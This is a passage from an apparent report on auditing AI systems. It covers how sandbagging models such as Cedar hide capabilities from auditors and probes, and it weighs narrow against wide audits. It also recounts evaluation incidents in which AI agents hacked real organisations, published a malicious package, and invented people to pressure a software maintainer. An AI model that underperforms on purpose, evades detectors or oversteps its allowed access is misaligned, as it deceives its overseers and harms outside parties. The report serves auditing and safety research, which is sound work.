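On four of the five tasks, Cedar's score fell between the reference model's and the score Cedar could really have achieved. An honest model of middling ability could have had the same scores. Cedar's tic-tac-toe score looks odd next to the reference model's 97%, but Maple, a large benign model, scored only 5%. More samples would have made these scores more precise, but the auditors would still have had no honest version of Cedar to compare them with.

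Being allowed to train the model gave the auditors a different kind of evidence, because training changes how the model responds, while prompting only elicits a response. The blue team also had 80 more hours in phase two, so its better result can't be attributed entirely to the change in access. But its new confidence about Cedar was based on the effects of the training.

Auditors could have a model trained on their demonstrations without seeing its weights. The developer could do the training and let the auditors question the resulting model. The auditors would still need a correct demonstration for each task, and one may not exist for open-ended work such as research. If another model writes the demonstrations, training on them may disrupt how a reasoning model works.

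### Later experiments

Several experiments in 2026 tested other ways of detecting sandbagging, but none repeated the whole game with new teams. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a black-box method called cross-context consistency, in which auditors ask the same question in several wordings. A model that really lacks an ability should fail in much the same way each time, whereas a model that is pretending has to choose how to fail, and its choices may be inconsistent. Cedar would be hard to detect this way because it copied a model whose failures were real.

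*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that this approach caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a false-positive rate of 5%. In the same study, deception probes caught 89% of cases when the comparison mixed different models, but only 2% when honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model. The probes had mostly learned to tell one model from another. This supports the blue team's reluctance to trust its probe, even though the probe happened to be right about Cedar.

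A simpler approach is to disguise the test. *Playing Dumb* describes a set of biosecurity questions, each written once formally, like an exam, and once casually, like an ordinary user's question. When the researcher told frontier models to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions. An auditor could run this test through any chat interface. The method works only if the model treats the two versions differently, so it would not expose a model like Cedar, which underperformed unless somebody supplied the password.

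A model's ability to hide a capability may also depend on the type of output. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that tests with structured outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice or free-form questions. That may be true of models that underperform because of something in the prompt, but it isn't a general rule, since a model trained to sandbag on coding in the practice game scored 41% without its password and 54% with it. None of these experiments tested whether models can hide an ability in images or speech.

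Training can also fail as a remedy in a way that the game did not reveal. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that training small models on correct demonstrations did not restore performance when the demonstrations lacked the cue that made the model underperform. Auditors should therefore train the model under the same conditions in which they test it, including the same standing instructions. The paper also found, again in small models, that internal probes flagged both harmless fine-tuning and sandbagging.

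It is also doubtful that models like Cedar know they are underperforming. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found limited evidence that existing model organisms hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Cedar may have learned to answer like a weaker model as a reflex. If so, auditors might learn nothing from asking it whether it is holding back or testing it with a lie detector, even if these methods work on models that knowingly lie.

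Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose reasoning openly mentions what they are hiding. Two of them sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on maths questions in English but perform normally in any other language. On new maths questions, these two models reasoned about sandbagging 94% of the time on average. The detectors that relied on internal activity or token probabilities still did poorly, with median accuracy between 50% and 65% across all 13 models, where 50% is chance. An AI judge that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

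The maths models also show that testing more widely can sometimes reveal what deeper access can't. Auditors who asked the same question in English and in French would see the difference in performance without any access to the internals. But this works only if the tests cover the conditions under which performance differs. In the practice game, the blue team translated the instructions into Mandarin and saw no consistent effect.

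### Sandbagging that nobody planted

All the sandbagging models described so far were trained or instructed to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls deliberately introduced cases "developer-induced" and contrasts them with "model-initiated" sandbagging, which arises from what the model has learned. There is little evidence of model-initiated sandbagging in deployed systems. A 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues is the usual citation for models that strategically underperform without being instructed to, but it used scenarios constructed to elicit scheming.

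The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for sandbagging in its own tests of AI models. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a 2025 series of updates by Bloom and Taylor, reported no overt signs of it in recent testing runs. METR's tests of o3, described earlier, gave a similar result. These findings are mildly reassuring about the models of that time, but they can't rule out well-hidden sandbagging, because Cedar showed no overt signs either.

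A model that began sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch than Cedar. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it did not need to think about when or how to do it. A model without such training would probably have to work this out, and Taylor and colleagues think detecting that reasoning may be the best hope of catching it. For this to work, auditors must be able to read the reasoning, which has become harder with GPT-6 Astra.

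Performance could be harder to restore in a model that underperforms to serve a goal of its own. A password-locked model has no reason to resist training, but this kind of model might perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and underperform again afterwards. In reinforcement learning, it might also fail so consistently that training never has a good attempt to reward. The game tested neither possibility, and both of its sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The success of training on a single demonstration is therefore encouraging evidence that planted sandbagging can be removed, but much weaker evidence that the same method would work on a model that resists.

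Sandbagging could also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention attempts to remove dangerous knowledge that only suppress it, and training against refusals that leaves a model appearing to comply but doing poor work. Neither would require the model to have a goal or a plan, so auditors could read every reasoning trace, correctly find no intention to deceive, and still badly underestimate what the model could do after a little training.

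## When a narrow audit is enough and what a wider one costs

Auditors who fix a small set of tests in advance get results that are easy to compare. If two office assistants answer the same 300 questions and the same grader scores them, a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference between the assistants. Free exploration makes results harder to compare, as the Petri results on reward hacking showed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It allows more flexibility in prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability.

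Fixing the tests in advance also leaves less room for false positives. Auditors who see the results first can keep trying scoring rules until one makes the model look bad, and developers can do the same to make it look good. Pre-registration makes such changes visible because evaluators file a dated plan before they collect any data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues note that pre-registration tends to reduce false positives in fields such as medicine and psychology, and they propose a version for AI.

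A narrow audit exposes fewer of the developer's secrets and is safer to run. For example, an assistant that can only write answers can't email a real client's file to a stranger during the test.

### An audit using only predictions

Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, from November 2026, shows how well a narrow audit can work. The researchers trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. Each model takes 25 inputs, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and returns one number for the risk of a bad outcome within six months. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model, one for each kind of flaw:

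- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular type of stroke.
- It reverses the effect of an established risk factor, for example by treating old age as protective.
- Its predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure above 159.

The flaws were large. A typical one would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is fairly wide, from 80% to 99%. The one flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script the researchers wrote for this task, which also used only predictions, found all 24 flaws.

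The script had an unfair advantage because its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show what it would have found without that hint. When auditors already know what kind of flaw to look for, a simple program may be all they need.

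This case was unusually favourable. The auditor had a complete list of the inputs and could change them one at a time. One planted flaw affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, but Astra still found it in every run because it could mark any invented patient as unconscious. An auditor of the office assistant has no such list. If the assistant misbehaves only when a request mentions a certain supplier, the auditor has to think of mentioning that supplier. The stroke models also had only one output channel, so the audit couldn't leave any out, and none of the models was concealing anything.

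Deeper access probably wouldn't have helped much. Besides looking for flaws, Astra wrote a formula that imitated each model. For the two unflawed neural networks, these formulas reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the predictions when Astra could only query the networks, and 95.1% when it also had their weights. The researchers did not test whether the weights would help it find flaws.

Across all the models, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation. An auditor who saw only predictions therefore obtained a close copy of each model, which weakens the argument that query-only access protects secrets. A language model would be much harder to copy this way, but limiting auditors to queries still may not protect everything.

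A narrow audit is enough when the claim it tests is equally narrow. A hospital can check whether a stroke model underestimates women's risk by examining the model's predictions, because the doctors will use only those. A company can check whether its assistant gives correct answers about holiday pay by testing the written answers. But that test leaves out most of what the company needs to know to judge whether the assistant is safe to connect to its mail server.

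### False alarms

Astra reported many other problems besides the planted flaws. Of its 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089 against the model. The pre-specified check looked at the model's average behaviour and required an effect of at least a quarter of the size of a typical planted flaw. The researchers expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 did, or 60%. They then sorted the failures into three groups:

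| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore not inventions. Nearly all of the 412 in the largest group were small steps in the predicted risk, which Astra had described more or less correctly. The 15% that the researchers couldn't find are closer to false alarms in the usual sense, though some may hold for the particular patient Astra constructed. The researchers chose the groups after seeing the results, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the 60%.

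The results on the clean models are more troubling. Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models, compared with 10.0 on flawed ones, and only three of the 24 clean runs produced an empty list. When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, which would be very useful to a reader who knew that the model was flawed. But in 11 of the clean runs, the researchers couldn't find the first listed problem in the model at all.

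Even careful auditors raise more false alarms when they check more things. Suppose auditors check an honest office assistant for five faults in each of four channels, and each of the 20 checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The auditors can bring the overall false-alarm rate back down to about 5% by allowing each check a rate of only 0.25%, but this stricter threshold makes real faults harder to confirm. With a standard two-sided test, each check would need about 1.9 times as many samples to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference, so the whole audit would need about 38 times as many samples as a single check at the original threshold.

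### Spreading a fixed budget

Most auditors can't multiply their budget by 38, so a wider audit often means fewer tests in each channel. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of written answers and nowhere else. By the detection formula given earlier, 300 written tests have a 95% chance of finding it. If the auditors spread the same 300 tests evenly over ten channels, only 30 are on written answers, and the chance falls to 26%. They would need 3,000 tests to keep a 95% chance in every channel.

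This example favours the narrow audit because the behaviour is in the channel that audit covers. If the behaviour is equally likely to be in any of the ten channels, 300 written tests find it less than 10% of the time, while the spread-out audit finds it 26% of the time. The narrow audit is the better choice only if the auditors think there is at least a 27% chance that the behaviour is in the written answers.

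The number of tests needed also depends on how often the behaviour occurs. Thirty tests are almost certain to reveal something that happens a fifth of the time, like the email leaks in the earlier example. Covering more channels therefore takes few extra tests when auditors are looking for common faults, but many when they are looking for rare ones.

The calculation also treats every test as equally expensive. A written question may cost less than a penny, while an email test needs a mail server, realistic files and someone to make sure no message reaches a real person.

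### Accidents when the model can act

In 2026, several tests of hacking ability reached real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left access open.

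In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a real website during a test at Irregular. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to notice. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of the environment and settings of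 every run. Such records would help settle whether the incidents came from one scenario or several.

An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different cause. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some prompts were set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had the right instructions.

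These tests were unusually risky because they involved telling models to attack something with some safeguards switched off. Testing whether an office assistant emails files to outsiders is far less dangerous, and using a simulated mail server removes most of the remaining danger. The incidents are therefore a better argument for careful containment than for limiting audits to written answers.

Containing a test takes extra work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should isolate the test from the internet by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. The prompt must state what the model may and may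 not do, and a monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. Irregular points out that cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use it. Accidents can also delay other audits. Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it drew up these rules.

In July, Anthropic described the accidents as mainly operational failures in which Claude believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. A later assessment added a fourth incident, and in it Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. A fixed list of tests could have included such an exercise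 only if somebody had thought of it.

### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Auditors can get some of the benefits of both approaches by exploring widely and then testing narrowly. An audit in two stages could go as follows:

1. The auditors try every channel that the deployed system uses and follow up anything odd. They record what they tried, and treat whatever they find as a lead that may turn out to be wrong.
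2. For each lead worth pursuing, they write down the exact claim, the number of tests, the scoring rule and the result that would confirm it.
3. They run new tests on the suspect model and on comparison models that they believe to be benign.
4. They report which leads they confirmed, which ones failed, and what they did not examine.

Suppose that during exploration the office assistant twice copies an outsider into an email, both times when the email mentions a particular supplier. The auditors then write 59 new tasks that mention the supplier, rather than repeating the original two, because a quirk in the wording of those two may have caused the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of such tasks, the auditors have a 95% chance of seeing it again. They also swap in other suppliers' names, as in the secret-loyalty tests, to check whether the supplier matters.

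The second stage also limits the false alarms that come from running many checks. If exploration produces three leads, the auditors can set the false-alarm rate for each confirmation at about 1.7%. The chance of wrongly confirming any of them is then at most 5%, however many checks they ran during exploration. This works only if the confirmation uses fresh tests and the auditors don't change the rules after seeing the results.

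Comparison models are necessary because benign models can also look suspicious, as the auditors in the sandbagging game found. A commercial system may have no version known to be clean. Auditors could use an earlier version or another developer's model, and Irregular says it usually tests a baseline model alongside the one due for release. Neither is certain to be benign, and any fault it shared with the audited model would look normal.

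Liu and Yang's study contains some evidence on the value of fresh data. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean stroke models that went beyond the established risk factors. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later. When the researchers first discarded the relationships that failed a test on the original patients, 33% of the remaining 103 held in the later ones. The first check helped, but two thirds of the relationships that passed it still failed in the later patients. Some of these may have been real but too weak to detect. For audits, Liu and Yang similarly recommend that the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it.

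Anthropic's response to its accidents also resembles the second stage. It built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the rules, and ran several models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to harmful actions, though 30% is still high. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

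An audit that explores first and then confirms what it finds will still usually miss rare behaviours, unless the auditors have a tip about where to look. If auditors with 300 tests use ten in each of ten channels to explore, they have 200 left for confirmation. Ten tests are usually enough to reveal a behaviour that occurs a fifth of the time in its channel, but they have only about a 10% chance of revealing one that occurs 1% of the time. If the auditors miss the behaviour while exploring, they have nothing to confirm.

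### What evaluation standards recommend

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on its draft guidance, the US standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". No published standard appears to recommend the whole two-stage design, but most of its parts have support in one source or another.

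NAAIMES comes closest on fresh tests. It recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls adjusting a test on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also treats pre-registration as best practice and asks evaluators to acknowledge what they left out. However, the guidance covers automated tests of ability and explicitly excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. Most of the hidden behaviours that would worry an auditor of the office assistant fall into those excluded groups.

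METR's (2025) template safety framework, which is based on the European Union's code of practice, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours. Carro and colleagues see no conflict between such exploration and pre-registration. Under their protocol, evaluators may depart from the plan or run extra analyses as long as they report doing so, and they can use one round of testing to develop questions for the next.

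Several papers suggest ways to handle the problem of running many checks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separating confirmatory from exploratory analyses, correcting for the number of comparisons, and keeping a sealed test set for the final confirmation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report how they handled multiple comparisons and which analyses they planned in advance. For randomised trials that make novel causal claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that corrects for simultaneous comparisons between models.

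### Time, money and access

The main objection to wider audits is that auditors rarely have time for them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions that evaluators need, an independent evaluation often takes at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Another evaluator, Irregular, typically has to deliver its results in 48 to 72 hours.

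Auditors could ask for more time, but they aren't in a strong position to insist. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. According to NAAIMES, evaluators with few resources may have to set priorities, and it is still unclear which of its recommendations they should put first.

A wider audit may also be harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many sources of variation to the result. If the office assistant fails an email test, the cause may be the model, its instructions, the mail software or another agent that sent it the task. The auditors would need extra tests to identify the cause, besides those that cover the additional channels.

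To confirm their leads, auditors need access to the same version of the model they explored. If the developer updates the assistant between exploration and confirmation, the auditors may be testing leads about a version that no longer exists. They also need comparable access to the comparison models, which may belong to a competitor. Their exploratory prompts usually pass through the developer's servers, so the auditors should keep the confirmation tests secret until they run them.

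With only four days, auditors may have to choose between the pre-specified tests and the exploration stage. Pre-specified tests make more sense when somebody will rely on a particular claim, for example that the assistant doesn't email salary files to outsiders. Exploration is more useful for a new kind of system, when nobody yet knows which faults to expect. In either case, the auditors can list what they did not examine, which takes very little time and requires no extra access.
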